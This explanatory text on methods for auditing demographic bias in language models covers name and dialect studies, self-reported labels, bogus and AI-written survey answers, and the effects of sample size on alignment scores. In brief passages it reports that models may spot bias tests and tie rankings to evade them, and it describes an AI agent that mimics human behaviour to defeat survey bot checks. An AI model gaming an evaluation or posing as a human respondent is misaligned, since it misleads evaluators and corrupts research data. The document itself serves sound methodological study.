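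Even a perfect judge could not have determined whether the model was reacting to race or to something else a name suggests. The list for Black women includes Latoya, Lakisha and Ebony, and the list for white women includes Meredith, Heidi and Susan. These names also suggest different generations and perhaps different social classes. Because the lists favour racially distinctive names, the study provides little evidence about Black users with names like Michael. The model may treat them the same as white users called Michael until something else in the conversation suggests their race.

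Changing the name doesn't change the request, so the method misses any difference in treatment that comes from what people ask about or how they write, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge. A score below 0.1% is good evidence that the name on file had little effect on most answers, but not that women and men were getting equally good help.

### Names in tests of newer models

Later audits suggest that the effect of names has shrunk, and in some cases reversed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on more than 24,000 pairs of applications each. An OpenAI model from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, one from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and by 2026 there was no detectable racial gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while models from 2024 onwards favoured women or neither gender.

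Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, job applications, loan files and emergency-room cases that differed only in the name. They used 40 full names, five for each combination of race and gender, so that the effect of one unusual name would not be mistaken for a group difference. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Models rated job applicants with Black names 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant after the correction.

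Medical tests suggest the same, but with less certainty. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) made 1,386 comparisons across 17 models and found no difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The results were precise for estimates of pain severity but less so for decisions about strong painkillers. The first of the paper's two studies used only two names per group and could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than who the patient was. The same white man received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and its settings.

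A null result can also mean that the model didn't infer the person's group from the signal. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure whether the models associated each name with the intended race, and they note that names also suggest social class, which their design can't separate from race. Young and Matthews cite a study of 14.8 million prompts by Tonneau and colleagues, in which different signals of the same group changed models' answers in different ways, sometimes in opposite directions. An audit that finds no effect from the name "Lakisha" therefore can't rule out an effect from the statement "I'm a Black woman".

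Models may also recognize that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave them four applications that were identical except for the name, the models always ranked them equal. When asked about the purpose of the request, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models may have tied the applications to evade the test, or simply because the applications were otherwise identical. They also tied every set that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, which supports the second explanation. The researchers had to mix applications of different quality to get an informative ranking.

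### Dialect as a signal

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, signalled race through grammar and spelling instead of names. They adapted the matched guise test from sociolinguistics, in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. A model might be given a tweet in African American English that begins "I be so happy when I wake up", or a version that begins "I am so happy when I wake up", and then predict what its author is like. Comparing the predictions shows what the model associates with the dialect, even though race is never mentioned.

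The study used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English that had the same meaning. It also used 2,000 tweets in each dialect that were not translations of each other, chosen for their strong association with African American or white people. This second set is closer to what a model would see in practice, but the tweets in the two dialects may also differ in topic. The results were similar for both sets.

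In one audit, twelve model versions, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, linked African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted its author 68.7% of the time if it was in African American English and 62.1% of the time if it was in standard English. For first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. These results show how dialect affects the models' choices, but they don't predict the decisions of a real legal tool, because no court would try someone on a tweet alone.

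When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the models chose only positive adjectives, but they linked African American English with negative ones such as "lazy". An audit that only asked about the group by name would have missed this prejudice. Larger models showed more of it, and training on human feedback improved what models said openly about African Americans without clearly changing how they reacted to the dialect.

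Dialect, like a name, can suggest class or education as well as race. To check some other explanations, Hofmann and colleagues repeated the test with Appalachian English and with text full of random errors. They concluded that a general dislike of dialects or non-standard text could not explain the results. This is stronger evidence than most name studies offer, but it doesn't show how models treat Black Americans when they write in standard English, as many do at least some of the time.

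More recent dialect tests give less reason to think the problem has gone away, though they measure different things. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) asked six open models to choose how a text should continue. Most preferred standard English even when the text was in African American English. Phi-4 did so 59.9% of the time, while Gemma-3 matched the dialect 63.4% of the time. The test doesn't measure how models judge the author, so a model could prefer standard English and still treat writers of both dialects fairly.

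*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) is closer to the original test. It used tweet pairs from the same collection and found that models showed more dialect bias when they rated the two writers together than when they rated them separately. Vohra and Ravikiran's study may have produced tied rankings instead because its applications differed only in a name. Two tweets in different dialects differ in nearly every phrase, which gives a model something besides race to justify its preference.

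Extending these tests to other dialects requires suitable texts, which auditors may have a language model write. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), a test about housing, took 260 of the tweet pairs and added versions in Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin written by a language model. Two native speakers of Nigerian English checked the new versions for meaning and authenticity, but the paper acknowledges that their dialect features reflect what a model has learned about Nigerian speech. If a tested model responds badly to these sentences, it may be partly because they exaggerate the dialect.

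## What people say about themselves

The simplest way to find out whether someone is conservative, Hispanic or a woman is to ask them. Many of the error rates for labels inferred from follows, names and writing come from comparing those labels with people's own answers. But those answers can be wrong too. People may misunderstand the question, find no option that fits, or lie to get paid. AI agents can also now fill in online surveys, so an answer may not come from a person.

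### Conservatives with liberal views

Roughly one in three Americans who call themselves conservative hold liberal views on both economic and cultural matters, though the figure varies between surveys. Political scientists call these people conflicted conservatives. Hardly anyone calls themselves liberal while holding conservative views. In *Ideological Labels in America*, Claassen, Tucker and Smith extended Ellis and Stimson's work on this to 14 issues, comparing the positions people took with the ideological labels they gave those positions. They found conflicted conservatism in more than 30% of Americans, most often on education and welfare spending.

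Kinder and Kalmoe argue in *Neither Liberal nor Conservative* that most Americans do not have an ideology the way politicians do. The political scientist Philip Converse concluded the same from surveys in the 1950s. Other scholars reply that people can have consistent principles that don't line up with the liberal–conservative scale. On either view, the label someone chooses for themselves is a rather poor guide to what they think about policy.

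Yeung and Quek (2024), in *Self-reported political ideology*, tested how much the words "liberal" and "conservative" affect people's answers. They surveyed 3,828 Americans, randomly assigning each person one of three questions. The first was the standard question from the American National Election Studies, with a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. The second added textbook definitions of both words. The third kept the definitions but dropped the words, so people placed themselves between a government that plays a strong and active role and one that upholds traditional values and otherwise intervenes as little as possible.

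| | Standard question | Definitions without the words |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats on the liberal side | 53% | 40% |
| Republicans on the conservative side | 71% | 49% |
| Correlation between ideology and party | 0.58 | 0.26 |

Adding the definitions while keeping the words hardly changed the correlation (0.56). People therefore seem to treat the words partly as party labels, and a Democrat may choose "liberal" because Democrats are supposed to be liberals. But some of the drop may come from the third question, which combines several issues in one scale, so a Republican who wants the government to cut taxes and ban abortion has no obvious place on it.

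Yeung and Quek also gave people four statements and asked whether each described a liberal, a conservative or neither. Only 36% got at least three right. The figure was 18% for Black respondents and 39% for everyone else. It was 28% for women and 45% for men. An auditor who compares Black conservatives with white conservatives may therefore be comparing people who understood the question differently.

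A gap between people's labels and their views can change an audit's result. Suppose 20% of conservatives with conservative views want more money for public schools, compared with 80% of conflicted conservatives. If a third of self-described conservatives are conflicted, 40% of the whole group want more money. A model that favours more money in 60% of its runs is 20 points away from people who call themselves conservative, but 40 points away from those who also hold conservative views. An auditor who reported only the 20-point gap would understate how far the model is from conservative policy views.

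### Party registration, race and the boxes on the form

A voter's party registration can differ from the party they identify with today, though the records many American states keep make party look more solid than ideology. The voter may have registered perhaps ten years ago and changed loyalties since. A conservative in a heavily Democratic city may also register as a Democrat to vote in the primary that in effect decides who becomes mayor. If a label based on the accounts a person follows disagrees with the voter file, the label may be right about the person's present loyalties.

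Survey researchers ask people about their identity directly, but they have to decide how to classify independents who say they lean towards a party. Counting them as Democrats or Republicans makes both groups larger and adds people with weaker party ties.

Reported race can change as well. *America's Churning Races* (Liebler, Porter and colleagues, 2017) linked people's answers in the 2000 and 2010 US censuses and found that about 6% gave a different race or Hispanic origin the second time. Changes were common among American Indians and people of more than one race, but much rarer among people who had reported being only white, Black or Asian and not Hispanic. Some of a labelling tool's apparent errors about American Indians and people of more than one race may therefore depend on the year they were asked.

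How people describe themselves also depends on the boxes available. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) analyses a 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which respondents first said whether they were Hispanic and then chose from five named races and "some other race or origin". There was no box for Middle Eastern people, so an Iranian American had to tick "white" or write something in. Mercer counted people as Black only if they ticked no other race and were not Hispanic. Someone who ticked both Black and white therefore counted as neither, but would count as both under the rule that Lockhart and colleagues used for names.

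### Impostors in small groups

Even a low rate of lying can ruin a sample of a small group. Suppose 1% of people belong to the group, all of them say so, and 2% of everyone else falsely claims to. Among 10,000 people there are 100 real members and 198 impostors, so about two thirds of those who claim membership are impostors. In general,

$$\text{share of impostors} = \frac{f(1-b)}{r\,b + f(1-b)}$$

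where *b* is the base rate, *r* is the share of real members who say they belong, and *f* is the share of other people who falsely say they do. If the group were half the population, the same 2% rate of lying would make only 2% of the claimants impostors.

If the impostors think like the general public, they also make the group look more like the public than it is. If two thirds of the sample are impostors, a real difference of 30 points would appear as 10 points.

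*Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2017) reports four studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Most people answered screening questions honestly, but a substantial number misstated their demographics or the products they owned in order to qualify. Wessling, Huber and Netzer (2017) describe a study for people who had written more than ten reviews on Yelp. Almost 900 Mechanical Turk workers began it, and all but 33 dropped out when the researchers asked for a screenshot as proof. Some who left may have been real reviewers who didn't want the bother, but it is hard to believe that most were.

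The rate of lying can be much higher than 2%. Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie* describes an experiment in which between 10% and 23% of participants in a paid survey about flu vaccination misled the researchers about whether they were eligible. Offering payment increased the lying, but offering more money didn't increase it further, according to Penn LDI's *Payment, Lying, and Research Eligibility*. At a rate of 10%, about 91% of the people claiming to belong to a group that makes up 1% of the population would be lying. An auditor who advertised for Native American chatbot users and didn't check their claims could end up mostly measuring how the chatbot treats people who aren't Native American.

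### Bogus answers in opt-in polls

Opt-in polls let people sign up online to answer surveys for small rewards. Some of these people, whom pollsters call bogus respondents, click through as quickly as they can without trying to answer truthfully. In 2022 Pew Research Center asked opt-in respondents whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. The true share of Americans who have one rounds to zero, but 12% of respondents under 30 said yes. Among those who claimed to be Hispanic, 24% said yes, compared with 2% of those who didn't.

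Bogus respondents can make a group appear to hold opinions it doesn't. In December 2023 an opt-in poll reported that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew put the same question to its panel, which it recruits by drawing home addresses at random, and 3% of that age group agreed. The opt-in poll also found that 48% of young adults opposed legal abortion, compared with 23% in Pew's panel. If a model opposes legal abortion in 20% of its answers, an auditor would place it 28 points from young Americans using the opt-in poll and 3 points from them using Pew's panel.

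Mercer's study covered 11,114 opt-in respondents shortly after the 2024 presidential election. It included four trap questions, such as whether people had visited the International Space Station (10% said they had) or used a social network that doesn't exist. 18% of respondents said yes to at least one, and people who claimed to be Hispanic were 22 percentage points more likely to do so than those who said they were white. Mercer offers two possible reasons. Researchers often look for Hispanic and young respondents, so claiming to be either gives access to more surveys. Surveys also tend to ask about Hispanic origin as a yes-or-no question, and bogus respondents tend to say yes to any question.

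Bogus respondents in opt-in surveys also report their votes unreliably. Respondents who said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions favoured Donald Trump over Kamala Harris by 30 points. In an earlier Pew study, which asked about the 2020 election, similar respondents had favoured Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points. Many apparently just name the winner. An auditor who groups opt-in respondents by their last vote will therefore tend to get more bogus respondents on the winning side.

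Trap questions removed most of the obvious cases, cutting the share of people who said yes to 10 or more questions from 7% to 1%. Keeping only respondents who matched a voter file raised the share to 12%. About half the sample had refused to give a name and address, and those people were mostly genuine, while some bogus respondents gave details that matched, possibly someone else's. The Twitter panels that researchers matched to voter files are less exposed to this problem because nobody paid those users to join.

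Yeung and Quek recruited people through Lucid, the same online marketplace that supplied Mercer's respondents. They removed anyone who finished in under five minutes, but Mercer notes that speed checks miss most bogus respondents. So some of the people who failed the quiz on "liberal" and "conservative" probably were not trying. Their lack of effort is less likely to explain the drop in the correlation between ideology and party, since random assignment should have put similar numbers of them in each group.

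### Survey answers written by AI

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes surveys without the usual signs of a bogus respondent. For each survey, the agent gave OpenAI's o4-mini an invented person's party, age, race, gender, education, income and home state. It kept a record of its earlier answers to stay consistent, and imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. When asked for the 50 state capitals, it gave 95.5% correctly with a postgraduate persona and 30% with one who hadn't finished high school.

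A survey label such as "Black, female, Democrat" would then describe a few words in a prompt. The model's own tendencies also affected the answers it gave as these personas. On a questionnaire that measures people's desire for social chaos, the model never endorsed two of the statements, whichever persona it was given.

Westwood's experiment shows that such an agent can work, but not how many people use one. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried to find out on seven platforms. They began with 12 tests and kept the five that caught AI agents but rarely flagged humans. Of 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. Online, the failure rate was 6.0% on Prolific, 11.8% on Cint, 19.6% on Qualtrics's panel and 41.0% on Mechanical Turk.

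*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 study of 5,200 respondents led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, detected AI agents in 11% to 16% of Mechanical Turk responses and in at most 1% on every other platform. The agents on Mechanical Turk looked more like old scripted bots than modern chatbots. Gordon and colleagues concluded that careless or dishonest humans are a bigger problem than AI agents.

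The two studies probably count different things. Gordon's main test is designed to catch software that takes the survey by itself. The tests by Zhang and colleagues also flag some kinds of pasting, so a person who copies an answer from a chatbot can fail. Zhang and colleagues' samples were small, with 76 to 205 respondents per platform. Prolific paid for Gordon's study, and the results favored the company. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood said outsiders can't check those results because Prolific hasn't released its detection tool to them.

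People who get help from a chatbot are probably more common than fully automatic agents. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke records from 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025 and found that about 9% had submitted text that probably came from AI or another outside source. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users in which roughly a third said they had used AI for open-ended questions.

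Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026, *Reply to Westwood*) criticise Westwood for treating this kind of chatbot help and autonomous agents as a single problem. They add that an agent can pass one survey much more easily than it can go undetected for months on a platform that checks identities and compares behaviour across surveys. The group has ties to Prolific, where one member, Gordon, works, but the distinction is useful to auditors. Someone who asks a chatbot for help may still have reported their race and party truthfully, whereas an agent invents those details along with its answers.

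### How AI-written answers flatter a model

Random clicking blurs the differences between groups. AI-written answers can also pull every group towards the model that the auditor is testing. If the model wrote a share *c* of a group's answers, the auditor measures

$$G' = (1-c)\,G + c\,P$$

where *G* is the distribution of the group's real answers and *P* is the model's. The measured difference between model and group, *P* − *G*′, is then only (1 − *c*) times the real one.

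Suppose the model in the mask example, which said yes in 60% of its runs, had also written 20% of the answers in each group. The auditor would record 68% of liberals saying yes instead of 70%, and 36% of conservatives instead of 30%. The model's alignment score would rise from 0.91 to 0.93 with liberals and from 0.74 to 0.79 with conservatives. The model would look closer to both groups than it is, and its liberal lean would look smaller.

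This calculation assumes that the model answers as it normally would. An agent with a conservative persona will instead imitate what conservatives think. If an auditor then prompts the same model to imitate conservatives, as He and colleagues did in their audit of 36 models, the model may score very well because some of the reference group's answers are also imitations.

Zhang and colleagues give some evidence that suspect answers can shift a survey's results. They asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the AI tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. Removing those who failed lowered the Mechanical Turk average from 2.33 to 1.22, much closer to the average of 0.86 among people tested in person. But people who use AI on surveys presumably think it more acceptable than others do, so answers to a question about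 taxes might have shifted less.

AI-written answers are probably a bigger risk for audits of writing or tone than for audits of multiple-choice answers, because people mostly use AI to answer open-ended questions. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that suspected AI answers were longer and more detailed than other answers. If an auditor used these answers as examples of how a group writes, a long-winded model could score well because it sounds like other models.

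### PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries. Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted AI to behave. They then started conversations with language models on subjects of their choice and rated the opening answers of up to four models. The highest-rated model continued the conversation. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers, each linked to the profile of the person who scored it.

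Kirk and colleagues found that the subjects people raised and the models they preferred depended on who took part. The profiles are detailed enough that an auditor can group people by more than race or gender, for example by how they described their own values. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the profiles and ratings to study models tailored to individual users.

But the groups quickly become small. The dataset includes samples of 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. That leaves at most 900 people for the other 73 countries, an average of about 12 each. In the American sample, a group that makes up 6% of the population would have 18 members, and five impostors would be more than a quarter of them.

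Letting people choose their own topics makes the conversations realistic, but two groups may rate the models differently because they asked different questions. An auditor comparing models should also use the opening ratings, since later ratings cover only the model each participant already liked best.

### The perceived-slant study

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked people to judge the models' slant directly, which avoided the need for a reference group's opinions. They showed 10,007 Americans pairs of anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and collected 180,126 assessments, according to Polarization Research Lab's summary, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw nearly every model's answer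 as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

People rated Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted, though all these models are now old. Telling a model to be neutral reduced the slant people saw, especially among Republicans. Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), which reproduces the study's abstract, reports that Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models.

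The overall result hardly depends on party labels, because it holds for all respondents together, but the agreement between parties depends on them more. Suppose real Democrats saw no slant and real Republicans saw a slant of 10 points. If 15% of those labelled Democrats were really Republicans, the Democratic average would be 1.5 points, which a study of this size might well detect. Mislabelling could therefore make Democrats appear to see a small slant, but not one nearly as large as Republicans see.

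Perceived slant also differs from the distance an alignment score measures. The researchers caution that people may see accurate information as partisan. If a model correctly says that human activity is warming the climate, some people will rate the answer as left-leaning, and a model that gave a vaguer answer could get a more neutral rating.

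## Survey panels as the picture of a group

People can tell an auditor which group they belong to, but an auditor studying opinions also needs to know what the group thinks. Most auditors learn this from a survey panel, a set of people who have agreed to answer questionnaires regularly. With a panel, auditors don't have to guess anyone's politics from their links or follows. But a few thousand people represent a whole country, and sometimes about thirty represent a group within it. Even if every answer is honest and given by a person, an alignment score can depend on who the panelists are, how many there are and how evenly their answers are split.

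### How OpinionQA scores a model

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built OpinionQA from 15 polls of Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions and covers 60 groups, such as Democrats, widowed people and Americans aged 65 and over. A group's reference distribution for a question is the weighted share of its members who chose each answer *a*:

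$$G(a) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,[x_i = a]}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where *x*ᵢ is person *i*'s answer, the bracket is 1 if that answer is *a* and 0 otherwise, and *w*ᵢ is the person's survey weight. Weights count people more heavily if the panel has too few like them. To get the model's distribution, Santurkar and colleagues gave it the question with lettered options and recorded the probability of each letter as its next output. They left refusals out on both sides.

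The Jensen–Shannon distance from the mask example would ignore the order of the answers. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" and a model that always answers "not at all" would both score 0. Santurkar and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how much probability has to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. For a question with *N* ordered answers, the alignment score is

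$$A = 1 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left|F_P(k) - F_G(k)\right|$$

where *F*(*k*) is the share choosing answer *k* or any answer before it, for the model (*P*) and the group (*G*). Here is one question with invented figures:

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Model | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Group, running total | 40% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
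| Model, running total | 10% | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Difference | 30 | 30 | 10 | 0 |

The differences add up to 0.70. Dividing by 3 gives 0.23, and subtracting that from 1 gives the model a score of 0.77. On the same scale, the model that outputs "a fair amount" for a group that says "a great deal" scores 0.67, and the one that outputs "not at all" still scores 0. The final score is the average over all the questions.

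The nine models in the original study, from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, are long obsolete. All 60 groups were closer to the general public than any of the models. Models trained only to predict text were closest to moderates and people on low incomes, while OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to liberals, graduates and the well-off. But the gaps between groups were small and could easily come from faults in the reference groups. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had similarity scores of 0.721 with liberals and 0.683 with conservatives, and AI21's j1-grande scored 0.786 and 0.800.

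The polls date from 2017 to 2021, so an auditor who uses OpinionQA on a new model compares its answers with what people thought five to nine years ago. Groups that have changed their minds since then will look less aligned with the model than they are.

### When a country is the group

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) did the same for countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,203 questions from Pew's surveys abroad and 353 from the World Values Survey, an academic study that repeats much the same questionnaire around the world. The score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, and every respondent within a country counts equally.

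"Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models" tested one early Anthropic model and found that its answers were closest to those of survey respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of American and 83% of Russian respondents chose the economy.

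Treating a country as one group hides its internal divisions, as Durmus and colleagues acknowledge. If half of a country's people live in cities, where 90% answer yes to a question, and half live in the countryside, where 10% do, then 50% of the whole country answers yes. A model that also answers yes half the time gets a perfect similarity score of 1 with the country but only 0.62 with either half.

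More recent models score higher on average, but their scores vary widely between countries. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, on 144 World Values Survey questions and 66 countries and territories. It used the OpinionQA score, but prompted each model to write out its predicted percentages. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.86. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 with the United States and 0.79 with Egypt and Myanmar, and its score with China was not especially high.

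Liu and colleagues also calculated how close each country is to the average of all the countries. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.89 with Chile, but the worldwide average is even closer to Chile than the model is. A country with opinions near the average will score well with almost any reasonable model, so its high score is weak evidence that the model reflects that country in particular.

### Who joins a panel

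Pew Research Center finds its panel members by mailing invitations, with a small reward enclosed, to random home addresses. In August 2026, 5,166 of the 5,602 panel members it contacted (92%) answered the survey, according to its *Methodology* (2026). But the response rate falls to 3% when it also counts everyone who ignored the invitation to join or later dropped out.

A low response rate doesn't bias a survey panel if the people who refuse to join think like the people who accept. But willingness to answer a pollster may correlate with opinions, particularly trust in institutions. In a hypothetical case, half of Republicans distrust institutions, and 2% of them join the panel, compared with 4% of other Republicans. Only a third of the panel's Republicans then distrust institutions. If 80% of those who distrust institutions and 40% of the others oppose a vaccine mandate, the panel's estimate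 of Republican opposition is 53%, when the true figure is 60%. A model that opposes the mandate in half its answers would appear to be 3 points from Republicans instead of 10.

Weighting can correct imbalances in traits that the pollster knows about. If 60% of the panel's Republicans have degrees but only 30% of all Republicans do, the pollster can count each graduate as half a person and each non-graduate as 1.75. If 50% of graduates and 30% of non-graduates favour a policy, this moves the estimate of Republican support from 42% to the correct 36%. Weighting also makes the estimate noisier. With these weights, 200 respondents give an estimate about as precise as 145 equally weighted ones.

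Weighting can't correct for distrust unless the pollster knows how common distrust is among Republicans. The population figures that pollsters weight to are mostly demographic, though Pew runs a separate survey to estimate how many Americans belong to each party and religion. SSRS's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey* (2026) describes the latest one, which reached 5,511 people online, on paper or by phone, with a response rate of 30%. Correcting the share of Republicans in the sample improves a poll of the whole country, but it helps little in an audit that compares parties, because it doesn't make the Republicans who answered more typical of Republicans in general.

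Opt-in panels are usually less accurate than randomly recruited ones. Pew Research Center (2023) compared three opt-in panels with three randomly recruited panels, including its own, in a study of 29,937 adults. It checked answers on matters such as voting and health against high-quality government data and found that the average error was twice as large on the opt-in panels. The errors were especially large for adults under 30 and Hispanic adults. NORC's *It's Time to Be Honest* (2025) reports that in a Pew evaluation of nine opt-in panels, errors for some groups reached 15 percentage points, even though such panels are often close to the right figure for the country as a whole.

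In *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, Enns and Marshall (2026) argue that random recruitment is no longer a useful sign of a survey's accuracy. They work for Verasight, which offers surveys both with and without random recruitment, while Pew and NORC run randomly recruited panels, so all of them have a stake in the question. The benchmarks used to check accuracy mostly cover facts about people's lives. A panel could be right about health insurance but wrong about the share of Hispanic Republicans who support legal abortion, which no government record shows.

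Auditors studying small groups have a financial reason to use opt-in panels. Pew notes that finding enough members of a small group by mailing random addresses is expensive, while opt-in companies advertise large samples of such groups.

### Why small groups look worse aligned

A small sample rarely matches its group exactly, and the mismatch tends to lower the alignment score. If a group splits 50–50 on a yes-or-no question, a survey of 1,000 people will typically be off by about 1 point, and a survey of 30 by about 7. A model that answers yes exactly half the time matches the group, but its score falls whether the survey is too high or too low, because any gap between the model and the survey lowers the score. The table gives the average score for three models.

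| Respondents | Model says yes 50% of the time | Model says yes 60% | Model says yes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

The accurate model's score falls by 6 points when the sample shrinks from 1,000 people to 30, which is more than the gap between text-davinci-003's scores for liberals and conservatives. The bad model's score doesn't fall, because sampling error is as likely to move the survey results toward the model's answers as away from them. Small samples therefore become a bigger problem as models improve.

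*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) measured this noise in the OpinionQA data with a bootstrap, which redraws a group's respondents at random many times, with repeats allowed, and measures how far each new sample falls from the original. The average distance was 0.012 for white respondents, 0.031 for Black respondents, 0.079 for Hindus and 0.089 for Muslims. The small model Mistral 7B, prompted to answer as a member of each group, was 0.145 from white respondents and 0.204 from Muslims. Some of the difference between those two distances is probably due to noise in the Muslim sample, though the noise can't simply be subtracted, as the table above shows.

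Combinations of traits produce even smaller groups. A typical Pew poll has only about thirty Black Republicans, according to Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026). In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, they tested how well eight models imitate people with two or three given traits. Unusual combinations seemed the hardest to imitate. For Republican atheists, the average error was 0.277, meaning that about 28% of the simulated answers would have to change to match the real ones. But sampling noise accounted for 0.099 of that error. After Rennard and Xypolopoulos corrected for noise in every group, unusual combinations were no harder than common ones. They warn that an audit without this correction will wrongly find that models are worse at imitating rare groups.

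The same mistake is possible when comparing countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found that about a fifth of the variation between societies in its survey was sampling noise, and that the noise was related to how developed a society is. A model could therefore seem less accurate about poorer societies partly because the survey had fewer respondents there. The study removed each society's noise before comparing the societies.

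### Using half the sample as a ceiling

To estimate the best score a model could realistically get, researchers can split a group's respondents into two random halves and score one half against the other, as if it were a model. Rennard and Xypolopoulos did this and found distances of 0.079 for groups defined by one trait, 0.120 for two and 0.147 for three. The distances for GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, were 0.212, 0.238 and 0.269. The noise between the halves rises about as much as the model's error, so the rising error does not by itself show that the model copes worse with people described by more traits.

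A model can beat this ceiling because each half has only half the respondents, which makes both halves noisy. Two halves typically differ by about twice as much as a perfect model would differ from the full sample. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) used models to predict, among other things, which questions would divide people by ideology, and split the human sample in two 1,000 times. On ideology, the two halves correlated at only 0.35, while one model correlated with a half at 0.47. A prediction without any noise would have reached about 0.59, the square root of 0.35, so the model's higher correlation doesn't show that it represents the group better than the group's own members do.

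Auditors can also account for uncertainty when they rank groups. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the groups its models matched worst, among groups of 15 to 350 respondents. It ranked them by the low end of a 95% bootstrap interval for the distance instead of the distance itself, so that a group of 15 would not top the list just by chance.

Scoring each person separately avoids the small-sample penalty. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a study of ten models and European survey data, measured how close a model's answer was to each person's, then averaged the results within groups. On a yes-or-no question, a model that answers yes gets a score equal to the share of the group that answered yes. A small sample makes that share less reliable but no lower on average. However, a model can never score above 0.5 for an evenly split group, no matter how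 well it reflects that group.

### Merging small groups

The simplest way to deal with small groups is to combine them. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, merged the people in OpinionQA into 13 groups and used a question only if more than 30 members of the group had answered it. But one of these groups, "previously married", includes both widowed and divorced people. OpinionQA had identified widowed people as a group that every model matched poorly, and merging them with divorced people could hide that.

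A minimum of 30 respondents is also fairly low because Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model picked the group's most common answer. If a group splits 60–40 between two answers, the less common answer will come out ahead in about one in eight samples of 31 people.

Pollsters can instead interview extra members of a small group and then reduce their weight in the national figures. Pew did this for Asian adults in a March 2026 survey. More interviews reduce the noise but don't add people the panel can't reach. Pew interviews in English and Spanish, so an older Vietnamese American who speaks neither is missing from the Asian sample no matter how large it is.

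Larger groups can also be used to estimate smaller ones. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that the opinions of real Americans with two traits are close to what simple addition predicts:

$$G_{AB} \approx G_A + G_B - G_{\text{all}}$$

If 60% of all adults, 80% of Black adults and 30% of Republicans support a policy, the estimate for Black Republicans is 80 + 30 − 60 = 50%. Across the pairs of traits studied, this rule was off by an average of 0.062, about a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's error when it imitated the same people. The rule would miss any opinion specific to people with both traits, but the data showed little sign of such opinions.

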